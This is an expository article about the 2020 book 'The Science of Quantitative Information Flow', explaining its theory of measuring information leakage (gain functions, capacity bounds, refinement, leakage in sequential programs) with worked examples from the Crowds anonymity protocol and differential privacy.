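# The Science of Quantitative Information Flow (2020): the book's theory, case studies and reception

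## What the book is and how it models a leak

Quantitative information flow (QIF) is the study of how much a system reveals about a secret. The secret might be a password or a patient's diagnosis, and the system might be a login program, a database that answers statistical queries, or a chip whose running time varies with the key it handles. *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) sets out a mathematical theory in which a leak is measured by its value to an adversary, meaning whoever observes the system's output and tries to benefit from what it reveals about the secret.

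Springer published the book, a 478-page monograph, in September 2020. Its six authors have different research backgrounds. Mário Alvim, of the Universidade Federal de Minas Gerais in Brazil, and Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis, of the University of Athens, work on security and privacy. Annabelle McIver, of Macquarie University in Sydney, studies the verification of probabilistic systems. Carroll Morgan, of the University of New South Wales, works on deriving programs from specifications and on proving operating-system kernels correct. Catuscia Palamidessi leads a research team at Inria Saclay in France and also works on concurrency theory. Geoffrey Smith, of Florida International University, applies QIF to cryptography.

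The book has 23 chapters in five parts. The first part is a single introductory chapter. Chapters 2 and 3 explain what a secret is and how to measure the threat to it. Chapters 4 to 12 model systems as tables of probabilities and cover capacity (the worst leak a system can cause) and refinement (when one system never leaks more than another). Chapters 13 to 17 extend the theory to sequential programs, including those with loops. The last six chapters are case studies, on topics including the Crowds protocol for anonymous communication, timing attacks on cryptography, voting, and differential privacy.

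The book is for students and researchers who know some discrete probability and undergraduate mathematics, and it includes exercises for use in a course. The publisher describes it as "unified, self-contained and comprehensive". "Unified" matters most, because the theory had developed in separate papers with overlapping authors and slightly different notations. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012), by four of the book's six authors, introduced the central device, the gain function, by generalising an earlier measure that counted only exact guesses. *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) worked out when two systems that look different leak the same. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues,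 2014), by all six, compared two ways of expressing leakage as a number. The model is easiest to follow through the small examples in these papers.

### Noninterference and Shannon entropy

The older approach to confidentiality was to forbid leaks outright by requiring noninterference, which means that hidden inputs have no influence on the outputs that outsiders see. In the lecture slides *Information Flow Security*, Le Guernic traces the idea to Cohen in 1977 and to Goguen and Meseguer in 1982. Florida International University's profile *Geoffrey S. Smith* credits Smith, one of the book's authors, with the first type system (a set of rules for checking a program's text) that guarantees noninterference.

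Useful programs break the rule of noninterference. *Preface to the special issue on quantitative information flow* (Andrés, Palamidessi and Smith, 2014) gives the basic example of a login program, which reveals, whenever it rejects a wrong password, that the real one is different. With a four-digit PIN, one rejection eliminates one candidate in ten thousand, but noninterference does not distinguish this program from one that displays the PIN on the screen. A statistical database breaks the rule by design, since its answers depend on the entries it should protect. Programs also often break it by accident, through their running time or power consumption.

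If some leakage is unavoidable, a defender needs a way to tell a small leak from a large one. The obvious candidate is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a secret that takes value x with probability π(x), it is

H(π) = −Σ_x π(x) log₂ π(x),

and a secret drawn evenly from 2^n values has exactly n bits of it. On this view a leak is the number of bits by which the output lowers the adversary's entropy on average, a quantity known as mutual information.

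A secret can have many bits of entropy and still be easy to guess, though. Suppose one value of the secret has probability 1/2 and 2^1000 other values share the remaining half equally. The likely value contributes half a bit, and the others, each with probability 2^−1001, together contribute 1001/2 bits, for a total of 501. An attacker who guesses the likely value is right half the time, but a single guess at a random 501-bit key, which has the same entropy, succeeds with probability 2^−501.

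In terms of guessing, Shannon entropy concerns the average number of guesses an adversary would need by brute force. McIver and colleagues object that this average can be enormous even when the first guess is likely to be right. In the lopsided example, it is about 2^998. Smith (2011) surveyed the alternative that several researchers had developed in response. This alternative starts from the probability that the adversary guesses the secret correctly in one try, which the book calls Bayes vulnerability. That probability is 1/2 for the lopsided secret and 2^−501 for the random key.

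### From prior to hyper-distribution

Before the system runs, the adversary knows something about the secret, such as that people like certain passwords or that a disease is rare. A probability distribution π over the secret's possible values, called the prior, describes this knowledge. The system is a channel, a table giving the probability of each output for each value of the secret. Each row corresponds to one value of the secret and sums to 1. For a deterministic program, every entry is 0 or 1; a program that makes random choices can also have entries in between.

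The adversary knows both the prior and the channel, so keeping the system's design secret does not count as protection. The adversary also has unlimited computing power, which McIver and colleagues discuss as a limitation of the approach. A public RSA key therefore counts as revealing the private key, since the first determines the second, however long the factoring would take.

Both of the 2014 papers use the same channel as an illustration. It has three possible secrets and four possible outputs:

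| | Output y1 | Output y2 | Output y3 | Output y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret x2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Secret x3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

If the prior is uniform, with probability 1/3 for each secret, multiplying every entry by 1/3 gives the probability that a particular secret and a particular output occur together. The column for y2 becomes 0, 1/6 and 1/9, and its sum, 5/18, is the probability of seeing y2. By Bayes' rule, dividing the column by that sum gives 0, 3/5 and 2/5. This is the posterior, the adversary's updated distribution over the secret after seeing y2.

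The same steps for the other columns give y1 a probability of 1/2 and the posterior (2/3, 0, 1/3). Output y3 has probability 5/36 and the posterior (0, 3/5, 2/5). Output y4 has probability 1/12 and the posterior (0, 1, 0), so anyone who sees y4 knows that the secret is x2.

Outputs y2 and y3 lead to the same posterior. The reason is visible in the original table, where every entry under y3 is half the entry under y2. Bayes' rule depends only on the proportions within a column, so an adversary who sees y3 knows exactly what she would have known after y2. She gains nothing by telling them apart, and the analysis can merge them into one case with probability 5/18 + 5/36 = 15/36. The names of the outputs do no work either. What remains is a probability distribution over posteriors, which the authors call a hyper-distribution, or hyper for short:

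| Probability of this posterior | 1/2 | 15/36 | 1/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret x1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret x2 | 0 | 3/5 | 1 |
| Secret x3 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 0 |

The hyper records what the adversary may come to know and how likely each case is. Averaging its columns, each weighted by its probability, gives the prior. For x2 the sum is 15/36 × 3/5 + 1/12 × 1 = 1/3. The adversary can expect to learn something from the output, even though the probability she assigns to each value stays the same on average.

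McIver and colleagues argue that this is the right level at which to study leakage, and they define an *abstract* channel as the mapping from priors to hypers. A table also contains details that don't affect this mapping: output labels, columns of zeros, and columns that are multiples of one another. They compare these to local variable names, dead code, and if-statements with identical branches in a program. In one of their examples, two tables have no column in common, yet both reduce to the same two-column table, with rows (1, 0), (1/4, 3/4) and (1/2, 1/2), so an adversary would have no reason to prefer either system. They also prove that the whole abstract channel can be reconstructed from the hyper for any single prior that gives every secret a nonzero probability, so the little table above fully describes how this system leaks.

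Bayes vulnerability can now be computed on both sides of the leak. Beforehand the adversary's best guess succeeds with probability 1/3. Afterwards she picks the likeliest secret in whichever posterior she ends up with, and on average she succeeds with probability

1/2 × 2/3 + 15/36 × 3/5 + 1/12 × 1 = 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/12 = 2/3.

The output has doubled her chances.

### Gain functions

Measuring a leak by the chance of guessing the secret in one try is a better foundation than counting bits, but it still describes only one kind of attack. Consider a secret of 64 random bits and two systems that process it. System A reveals everything except the last three bits. System B reveals the whole secret if the last three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise outputs a fixed message. Each system raises Bayes vulnerability from 2^−64 to almost exactly 1/8, so they are equally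 bad by that measure.

Most defenders would care which of the two they had. If the adversary can make eight guesses, she always finds the secret under A, but still only about one time in eight under B. B is more dangerous if a wrong guess sets off an alarm and ruins her, because she can wait for the cases in which she is certain. Under A her chance is never better than one in eight, so she may prefer not to guess at all.

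The gain function puts these circumstances into the mathematics. The adversary has a set W of possible actions, and g(w, x) says what action w is worth to her when the secret is x. An action can be a guess at the secret, but it can also be a guess at part of it, a list of several guesses, or a decision to do nothing. She takes the action with the best expected gain, and that expected gain is the prior g-vulnerability:

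V_g(π) = max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x).

After output y she does the same with her posterior, which may lead her to a different action. The posterior g-vulnerability is the average over outputs,

V_g[π, C] = Σ_y p(y) V_g(π_y),

where C is the channel, p(y) is the probability of output y and π_y is the posterior that follows from it. It is never lower than the prior g-vulnerability, because she can always ignore the output and do what she would have done anyway. Bayes vulnerability is the special case in which the actions are guesses at the exact secret, with a gain of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one.

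The g-leakage is the rise from the first quantity to the second, and there are two ways to express it:

multiplicative g-leakage = V_g[π, C] / V_g(π)

additive g-leakage = V_g[π, C] − V_g(π).

The 2012 and 2014 papers usually report the logarithm of the ratio. This only changes the scale, so that a doubling is a leak of one bit.

Applying four gain functions to the hyper above gives four different assessments of the same channel. The first row is the Bayes case.

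| What the adversary gains from | Prior | Posterior | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the secret in one try | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Naming the secret in two tries | 2/3 | 1 | 3/2 | 1/3 |
| Saying correctly whether the secret is x1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 5/4 | 1/6 |
| Naming the secret in one try, with a loss of 2 for an error and the option to abstain | 0 | 1/12 | undefined | 1/12 |

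With two tries, the adversary always succeeds, since no posterior leaves more than two candidates. With the penalty, she abstains before seeing the output, and afterwards her expected gain is positive only for y4. Output y1 gives her a two-thirds chance of being right, for an expected gain of zero. The penalty row has no ratio because her expected gain beforehand is zero. Negative gains generally cause problems for ratios but not for differences, and the original definition kept all gains between 0 and 1.

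Other gain functions reward a guess for being close to the truth, or for getting some digits right. Gain functions can also express the older entropies, as Alvim and colleagues showed in their 2014 paper on additive leakage. To measure the average number of guesses, an action is defined as an ordering of all the possible secrets, and the gain is −i when the true secret is in position i. The best ordering runs from most to least likely, and the additive leakage is then how many fewer guesses are needed on average after seeing the output.

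Shannon entropy needs a more complicated gain function, in which each action is a probability distribution ω over the secrets. If the true secret is x, the gain is log₂ ω(x), which is zero when ω gives x probability 1 and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Gibbs' inequality implies that the adversary does best by choosing the distribution she actually believes. Her expected gain is then −H(π), and the additive leakage equals mutual information. For the 3-by-4 channel, the leakage is about 0.72 bits, as her entropy falls from 1.58 to 0.86.

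So Shannon's measure is one member of the family, though a slightly unusual one. It needs infinitely many actions and gains with no lower bound, so Alvim and colleagues left it out of the finite setting in which they proved their results on capacity. Writing it as a gain function also makes the earlier complaint more precise. Mutual information measures the value of a leak to someone who is rewarded for the accuracy of her forecasts on a logarithmic scale, and a password thief is rewarded differently.

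### Ratio or difference

For a fixed prior and gain function, the ratio and the difference always rank two channels in the same order, because both compare against the same prior vulnerability (which must be above zero for the ratio). But they can give very different impressions of whether a leak is serious.

Suppose 1,000 users each have a random 10-bit password, and a program picks one user at random and outputs that user's name and password. If the adversary wants the complete list of passwords, the output raises her chance of guessing it from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990, a factor of 2^10. If any single password will do, her action is to choose a user and guess that user's password, and she earns 1 if she is right. Her best chance then rises from 2^−10 before the program runs to 1 afterwards, because she can repeat what she saw, and this is also a factor of 2^10.

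Both leaks are 10 bits by the multiplicative measure. Yet in the first case the adversary's chance of success is negligible before and after the leak, while in the second it rises from one in 1,024 to certainty. The difference between her chances before and after separates the cases, since it is less than 2^−9990 for the whole list and about 0.999 for the single password. Alvim and colleagues had already used this example in 2012 with the gain function for a single password, and the ratio came out the same, so choosing the right gain function did not fix the problem by itself.

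The difference can also be misleading. Alvim and colleagues note that a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 both amount to 0.3, though the first turns a secret that was practically safe into one that is compromised three times in ten. They suggest, "roughly speaking", that a leak is significant only if both measures are large. This is a rule of thumb, and they give no theorem to support it and no threshold for "large".

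The two measures also respond differently to changes in how a defender states the gains. Doubling every gain doubles the difference without affecting the ratio. If a constant is added to every gain, the difference stays the same, but the ratio generally changes. The additive form is therefore natural when gains are sums of money. If g gives the adversary's profit in dollars, the additive leakage is the increase in her expected profit from observing the system, which she can compare with the cost of the attack.

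## What the theorems prove: capacity, refinement and programs that change their secrets

Every leakage figure depends on a prior and a gain function, and a defender is rarely sure of either. People do not choose passwords uniformly, for instance, so a uniform prior is a poor default. The value of information can also change. Alvim and colleagues give the example of someone's favourite dish, which is fairly harmless to reveal until medical researchers connect diet with a disease. In *Capacity*, the book's seventh chapter, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020) therefore look for the worst leakage that a given channel could cause.

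### The worst case

For the ratio, the answer is surprisingly easy to compute. Take any prior π and any gain function g without negative gains, and write C(x, y) for the channel's entry in row x and column y. The posterior g-vulnerability is

V_g[π, C] = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x).

Now replace each entry C(x, y) with m(y), the largest entry in its column. Since no gain is negative, this cannot lower the total, and since m(y) is the same for every secret and action, it can move to the front:

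V_g[π, C] ≤ Σ_y m(y) max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x) = V_g(π) Σ_y m(y).

Dividing by V_g(π) shows that the multiplicative leakage is at most the sum of the column maxima. This is the "Miracle" theorem, from the 2012 paper that introduced gain functions. A uniform prior and a single guess always reach the bound, because with n secrets the adversary's chance of guessing correctly is 1/n before seeing the output and Σ_y m(y)/n after. The sum of the column maxima is therefore the channel's multiplicative capacity.

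In the three-by-four channel of the previous section, the column maxima are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. They add up to 2, so no adversary can more than double her expected gain. A login program that answers only "accept" or "reject" has two columns with no entry above 1, so one attempt can at most double her expected gain. Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, note that allowing several guesses never raises the capacity above its one-guess value. Extra guesses improve the adversary's chances before the leak as well as after it.

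The theorem also explains the puzzle of the 1,000 random passwords, where changing the gain function left the ratio at 2^10. That program has 1,000 × 1,024 possible outputs, each with a column maximum of 1/1,000, so its capacity is 1,024, or 2^10. The adversary who wanted the whole list already achieved this ratio, so no other gain function could produce a larger one.

A channel can also be far below its capacity for one adversary and at it for another. Alvim and colleagues use a cancer test that comes out positive for 90% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it:

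| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| No cancer | 0.07 | 0.93 |

If 1 person in 125 is ill, a positive result raises the probability of cancer only to about 9%. The best single guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so the one-guess leakage is zero. But the capacity is 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83, and some adversary reaches it with this same prior. Suppose she earns 1 for correctly identifying an ill person and 1/124 for correctly identifying a healthy one. Before the test, either guess has an expected reward of 1/125. After it, she follows the result and expects 0.90/125 + 0.93/125, which is 1.83 times as much. Alvim and colleagues prove that rewards in inverse proportion to the prior probabilities reach the capacity of every channel, as long as the prior gives every secret a nonzero probability.

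Calculating the worst additive leakage requires a limit on the size of the gains, because doubling every gain would double the leakage. Alvim and colleagues require that, for any one action, the gains for different secrets differ by at most 1. If a fraction a of people are ill, the worst additive leakage of the cancer test is then 1.66a(1 − a). This is 0.415 when half of them are ill but only about 0.013 when 1 in 125 is, so the test can almost double an adversary's expected gain while adding very little to it.

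How hard it is to find the worst case depends on what the defender knows. The 2014 results were as follows:

| What the defender knows | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|
| The prior | Sum of column maxima | Computable in time proportional to the size of the channel's table |
| The gain function | Sum of column maxima for one guess; no efficient method known in general | NP-complete for one guess |
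| Neither | Sum of column maxima | An optimisation over priors, with no general formula |

"NP-complete" means that an efficient algorithm for this problem would yield one for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The precise problem is to decide whether the additive one-guess leakage can reach a given threshold under some prior. The worst prior is always uniform over some subset S of the secrets, and its leakage is

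(σ_S − 1) / |S|,

where σ_S is the sum of the column maxima within the rows of S. For the three-by-four channel, the worst subset is {x1, x2}. Those two rows have no output in common, so the adversary's chance rises from 1/2 to 1, a difference of 1/2. The uniform prior on all three secrets gives only 1/3. With n secrets there are 2^n − 1 subsets to consider, and Alvim and colleagues show that any method for finding the best one could also solve set packing, a standard NP-complete problem about choosing sets that do not overlap.

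### When one channel is always safer

Capacity is a single number, and two systems with almost the same capacity can suit different attackers, as the two 64-bit programs of the previous section show. The capacity of a deterministic program is its number of possible outputs, which is 2^61 for System A (which leaks all but the last three bits) and 2^61 + 1 for System B (which leaks everything one time in eight). Yet A leaks more to an adversary who has several guesses (three are enough, as Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out), and B leaks more to one who is penalized for wrong guesses.

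A defender who wants to replace one component with another needs a comparison that does not depend on such details, and refinement provides one. Channel D refines channel C if D = CR for some channel R, where CR is the matrix product. R is a post-processing step that turns each output of C into a new output, possibly at random, without access to the secret. For example, a program that reveals a person's country of birth refines one that reveals the state or province, because the state or province determines the country. Neither of the 64-bit programs refines the other, because the output of A does not determine whether the last three bits are zero, and the fixed message from B does not determine the first 61 bits.

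The "Coriaceous" theorem states that D refines C exactly when D never leaks more than C, for any prior and any gain function. The proof that refinement guarantees this is short. An adversary who observes C's output can apply R to it herself, so she can do at least as well as if she had observed D's output.

In 2012 the converse was still a conjecture, proved only in special cases. McIver and colleagues later proved it in general with a geometric argument. They suppose that D does not equal CR for any R, and treat each table as a point in a space with one coordinate per entry. The tables of the form CR make up a closed convex set that does not contain D, so a hyperplane separates D from the set. The hyperplane's coefficients, shifted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, give one number for each pair of a secret and an output of D. These numbers define a gain function whose actions are the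 outputs of D. Under this gain function and a uniform prior, D leaks strictly more than C.

So whenever refinement fails, there is a specific adversary who benefits. McIver and colleagues give a pair of channels for which the one-guess measure misses her:

| | D: y1 | D: y2 | C: z1 | C: z2 | C: z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret x1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Secret x2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
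| Secret x3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the adversary gets one guess at the secret, D never leaks more than C under any prior. But suppose she only wants to say whether the secret is x3. With a uniform prior, she is right 2/3 of the time before seeing any output. Observing C leaves her chance of being right at 2/3, whereas observing D raises it to 25/36. D therefore doesn't refine C. For larger tables, a defender can check refinement by linear programming, since the conditions on the unknown entries of R are linear equations and inequalities.

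Statisticians had reached essentially the same result decades earlier. In *The Comparison of Experiments* (1951), David Blackwell compared experiments, which are tables like channels but with the unknown state of the world in place of the secret. One experiment is at least as useful as another for every decision problem exactly when randomised post-processing of its results can reproduce the other. The papers on leakage reached the theorem through the semantics of probabilistic programs and applied it to adversaries.

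In *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow*, Américo, Alvim and McIver (2018) show a limitation of refinement. Replacing one component of a system with a more secure one can increase the leakage of the whole system. For example, a system might hold a secret bit and toss a hidden coin to decide which of two components will run. One component prints the bit and the other prints its opposite. Each would reveal the secret on its own, but together they print a random digit that reveals nothing. If a defender replaces the second component with one that always prints 0, which leaks nothing by itself, a printed 1 proves that the secret is 1.

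Another objection is that refinement is too strict, since a gain function built from a hyperplane may not describe any realistic attacker. McIver and colleagues reply that it is prudent to assume as little as possible about the adversary. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) gives a stronger answer by showing that even a strange gain function is equivalent to an ordinary guess about a different secret. Given any gain function that makes one program leakier than another, the paper constructs a second secret, correlated with the first, that the adversary is more likely to guess in one try after running the leakier program than after running the other.

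### Secrets the system never handles

Leakage about such a second secret is called Dalenius leakage, after the statistician Tore Dalenius, who proposed in 1977 that a database should reveal nothing about an individual that could not be learned without it. Cynthia Dwork later proved that no useful database can meet this standard. In her example, the adversary already knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of Lithuanian women's heights then reveals Turing's height, even though he isn't in it.

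The leak is unavoidable, but Alvim and colleagues prove a limit on its size. Let Z be the outside secret, and let p(x | z) be the probability that the system's own secret is x when Z has the value z. For an adversary interested in Z, the system behaves like a channel with entries

D(z, y) = Σ_x p(x | z) C(x, y).

Each entry in column y of D is a weighted average of the entries in column y of C, so it is no larger than the largest of them, and the column maxima of D add up to no more than those of C. The multiplicative leakage about Z is therefore at most the capacity of C, whatever the correlation. If a patient's cancer test also carries information about her sister, the test cannot multiply any adversary's expected gain from the sister's diagnosis by more than 1.83, even if geneticists discover the connection years later. Similarly, the additive leakage about Z is at most the worst additive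 leakage of C under the system's own prior.

The theorem is useful because the defender does not need to list the correlations, or even know that they exist. But it rules out very little when the capacity is large, as it may be for a database that publishes thousands of exact figures.

### Programs that update their secrets

A channel leaves its secret unchanged, but most programs overwrite their variables as they run. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative information flow in sequential computer programs*, begin the book's fourth part by moving from channels to programs. The model they use is the hidden Markov model, a process whose state changes out of sight while it emits signals that an observer can see. McIver, Morgan and Rabehaja, in *Abstract Hidden Markov Models*, describe each step of a program by two tables. The channel C gives the probability of each output,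 and a second table, M, gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. From state x, the probability of printing y and moving to x′ is

C(x, y) M(x, x′).

The probability of two consecutive steps is the product of their probabilities, summed over all possible states in between. When the program ends, the adversary has seen a sequence of outputs and has a posterior for the final value of the secret. A program therefore maps a prior on the initial state to a hyper on the final state.

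The order of the steps matters. Suppose x is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and we have two programs to compare. The first prints whether x is even or odd, then halves it, rounding down. If it prints "even", x was 0 or 2 and is now 0 or 1. If it prints "odd", x was 1 or 3 and is also now 0 or 1. Both outputs lead to the same posterior, (1/2, 1/2), so the hyper has only one column and the program leaks nothing about the final x.

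The second program halves x first and then prints whether the new value is even or odd. Since that value is 0 or 1, the output reveals it completely.

| Chance of guessing in one try | Final x, without the output | Final x, with the output | Initial x, without the output | Initial x, with the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print parity, then halve | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Halve, then print parity | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

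The first program's apparent safety depends on the uniform prior. If x could only be 0 or 3, "even" would mean that the final value is 0, and "odd" would mean that it is 1. McIver, Morgan and Rabehaja find the same effect in a program that prints one of two secret bits and then, half the time, inverts both. They warn against assuming a uniform distribution just because one knows nothing about the secret.

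The programs in the last two columns of the table both double the chance of guessing the initial x, but a hyper on the final state leaves this out. The omission is harmless if a program will only ever run alongside others that use x and nothing else. Applying a second step to each posterior in the first step's hyper and averaging the results gives the correct final hyper.

Comparing programs only by their final hypers can miss leaks about other variables. Bordenabe and colleagues compare a program that sets x to 0 with one that prints x and then sets it to 0. Under every prior, both leave the adversary certain that x is 0, so their final hypers are identical. But if an earlier line of code had copied x into another variable, z, the second program would reveal z and the first would not, even though neither program mentions z. They call this *collateral leakage*, and it is the Dalenius problem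 in a setting where the secret can change.

Their main example is about changing a password. There are three possible passwords, A, B and C, all equally likely. One user, Lax, picks a new password at random and may happen to keep the old one. Another, Strict, must pick a different one. An onlooker then sees one letter that is *not* the new password, which leaves two equally likely candidates for either user's new password. This reveals nothing about Lax's old password, but that letter has a probability of 1/2 of being Strict's old password, up from 1/3. If Strict still uses his old password on another site, the rule that he must pick a different one has put his other account at greater risk.

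Bordenabe and colleagues solve this by mapping each prior to a hyper on pairs of initial and final states, which preserves correlations with earlier values after the update. They prove that if one program refines another in this richer sense, it still does so when any number of extra variables are added to both. Keeping the initial state is therefore enough, without considering every possible z separately.

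The capacity bound also applies to programs that change their secrets. If we ignore the final state, such a program is a channel from its initial state to its complete sequence of outputs, and the capacity of that channel limits the leakage about any correlated secret. Bordenabe and colleagues apply this to an algorithm for raising a number to a secret power, as some encryption schemes do. The algorithm repeatedly divides the exponent by a small number, and a side channel reveals whether each division is exact. Dividing by 2 every time leaks all 8 bits of an 8-bit exponent. If the program secretly chooses between 2 and 3 at each step, the bound falls to 4.88 bits, and with 2, 3 and 5 it falls to 3.51. The same bounds limit the leakage about any other key correlated with the exponent.

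### From the table to the real system

All of these results take the channel as given, so they cannot show that its table is missing a column. If the table for a login program lists only "accept" and "reject", its capacity is at most 2, however much the program's running time reveals. Américo and colleagues add that finding the right channel for a real system is often difficult, and that some channels are too large to analyse. For instance, the Dining Cryptographers protocol lets a group of diners find out whether one of them paid the bill without finding out who. Each diner announces a 0 or a 1, so every additional diner doubles the number of possible outputs.

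The theorems also assume that the adversary has unlimited computing power. McIver and colleagues illustrate this with a secret prime number p. One system outputs p², and another outputs pq, where q is a random prime one bit longer than p. Each output determines p, so the theory treats the two systems as the same abstract channel, and each refines the other. But computing the square root of p² is quick, whereas recovering p from pq requires factoring it, which cryptographers assume is infeasible for large primes.

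The proof of the Coriaceous theorem's easy direction fails here because the adversary would have to do the post-processing herself, and turning pq into p² is as hard as factoring. McIver and colleagues suggest that a weaker version should hold if the post-processing is efficient to compute, but they do not prove it.

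## What the case studies calculate: anonymity and differential privacy

In each of the case studies that close the book, Alvim and colleagues derive a channel from a description of how a system should behave, then calculate the channel's leakage. They do not observe deployed systems, so the results do not account for implementation bugs or users who ignore the rules.

Deriving the channel can take most of the effort in an analysis. *Formal Analysis of the Information Leakage of the DC-Nets and Crowds Anonymity* (Américo, Vaz and colleagues, 2017) derives it for two anonymity protocols by writing each one as a random process and using a program called a model checker to compute the probability of every output for every secret. For a very small example of Crowds, the channel can be derived by hand.

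### Hiding in a crowd

*The Crowds protocol* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) applies the theory to a system for browsing the web anonymously. Reiter and Rubin designed the system at AT&T Labs in the late 1990s and described it in *Crowds*. A user joins a group, called the crowd, and her computer passes her request to a member chosen at random, possibly herself. That member forwards it to another random member with probability p_f, and otherwise submits it to the website. Each new recipient makes the same choice.

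The first hop always goes to a random member, so every member is equally likely to submit the request to the website, whoever started it. The channel from the initiator to the website therefore has identical rows, and the website learns nothing about who the initiator is.

Corrupt members learn more because they see who passed them the request. That person, whom Américo and colleagues call "detected", is the most likely initiator, because the initiator is on every path and other members may not be.

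Suppose three members are honest and one is corrupt. The first hop reaches the corrupt member with probability 1/4, and the initiator is then the one detected. Otherwise some honest member holds the request, each of the three with equal probability, and what happens next no longer depends on who started it. If p_f = 1/2, the chance D that the corrupt member still receives the request satisfies

D = 1/2 × (1/4 + 3/4 × D),

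so D = 1/5. These later detections have a total probability of 3/4 × 1/5 = 3/20, or 1/20 for each honest member. The initiator's total is 1/4 + 1/20 = 3/10. The same steps give the other columns:

| | p_f = 0 | p_f = 1/2 | p_f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator detected | 1/4 | 3/10 | 1/2 |
| Each other honest member detected | 0 | 1/20 | 1/4 |
| Nobody detected | 3/4 | 3/5 | 0 |
| Adversary's chance of naming the initiator | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
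| Her expected gain if errors cost 1 and she may abstain | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

(With p_f = 1, no honest member ever submits anything, so this is a limiting case and not a usable setting.)

If the three honest members are equally likely to be the initiator, the adversary starts with a 1/3 chance of naming the right one. Observing the protocol raises this to 1/2, a factor of 1.5, however much forwarding there is. This is because every detection after the first hop points to a random honest member, and accusing that member is right a third of the time, the same success rate as guessing without a detection.

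The last row of the table shows a benefit of forwarding that the one-guess measure doesn't capture. In this row, a correct accusation scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and abstaining scores 0. Without forwarding, a detected member is always the initiator. The probability falls to 3/4 with p_f = 1/2 and to 1/2 with p_f = 1, at which point accusing scores no better on average than abstaining.

Refinement shows that more forwarding never helps any adversary, whatever her prior and gain function. The channel for p_f = 1/2 can be built from the output of the protocol with p_f = 0 by keeping every detection and, when nobody is detected, naming a random honest member with probability 1/5. The initiator is then named with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 3/10, and each of the other honest members with probability 1/20. Replacing every remaining "nobody" with a random honest member gives the channel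 for p_f = 1. More forwarding is therefore equivalent to adding false accusations to the output.

The argument relies on every member being able to reach every other. Américo and colleagues also modelled a crowd on a grid, where members can pass requests only to themselves and their four neighbours. On a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap around, the website gains information about the initiator even if nobody is corrupt. If p_f = 0, the submitter is the initiator or one of its four neighbours, each with probability 1/5, so the website's chance of guessing the initiator correctly rises from 1/9 to 1/5.

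### Probable innocence

Reiter and Rubin had their own standard for Crowds, "probable innocence", which requires that the sender appear no more likely to be the initiator than not. For a crowd of n members, c of them corrupt, they proved that it holds if p_f is above 1/2 and

n ≥ (c + 1) × p_f / (p_f − 1/2).

With n = 4 and c = 1, probable innocence requires p_f = 1. The column for that value is also the only one in the table in which the cautious adversary gains nothing. She accuses someone only if the probability of being right exceeds 1/2, so under a uniform prior, the output is no use to her when probable innocence holds.

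Probable innocence is much less informative about other adversaries. In a crowd of 100 with 10 corrupt members and p_f = 3/4, it holds comfortably, since the condition requires only 33 members. But the adversary's chance of naming the initiator in one guess rises from 1/90 to 11/100, almost tenfold. In general it rises to (c + 1)/n, again regardless of p_f. Whether this matters depends on what the adversary does with an 11% suspicion. Reiter and Rubin expected probable innocence to stop many attackers from acting on their suspicions, and they advised users who wanted to avoid suspicion altogether to insist on a stronger guarantee.

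### Differential privacy as a condition on columns

The book's final chapter is about statistical databases. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the answers, usually by adding random noise. In the channel, each row is a possible database and each column a possible answer. If two databases differ in only one person's data, then in every column the entry in one's row must be at most e^ε times the entry in the other's. A small ε means strong protection, and at ε = 0 all the rows are identical.

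In 2011 Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, worked out how much such a channel can leak. Let there be u people, each with one of v possible values, where "not in the database" counts as a value. If all v^u databases are equally likely beforehand, the one-guess leakage in bits is at most

u log₂( v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) ).

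Their proof uses the symmetries of the set of databases, but there is a shorter way to see where the formula comes from. Let m be the largest entry in some column. A row that differs from the row of m in d people's data has an entry of at least m e^(−εd), and there are (u choose d)(v − 1)^d such rows. By the binomial theorem, the column adds up to at least

m (1 + (v − 1) e^(−ε))^u.

Each of the v^u rows sums to 1, so the whole table sums to v^u. The column maxima therefore add up to at most

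( v / (1 + (v − 1) e^(−ε)) )^u,

and the logarithm of this is the bound. Since the sum of the column maxima is also the capacity, no other prior and no other gain function without negative gains can produce a larger ratio. Alvim and colleagues construct a channel that reaches the bound for every ε, so nobody can improve it.

If the rest of the database is fixed and only one person's value is secret, the leakage is at most a factor of v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε). This bound does not depend on u, the number of people in the database, and is never more than e^ε.

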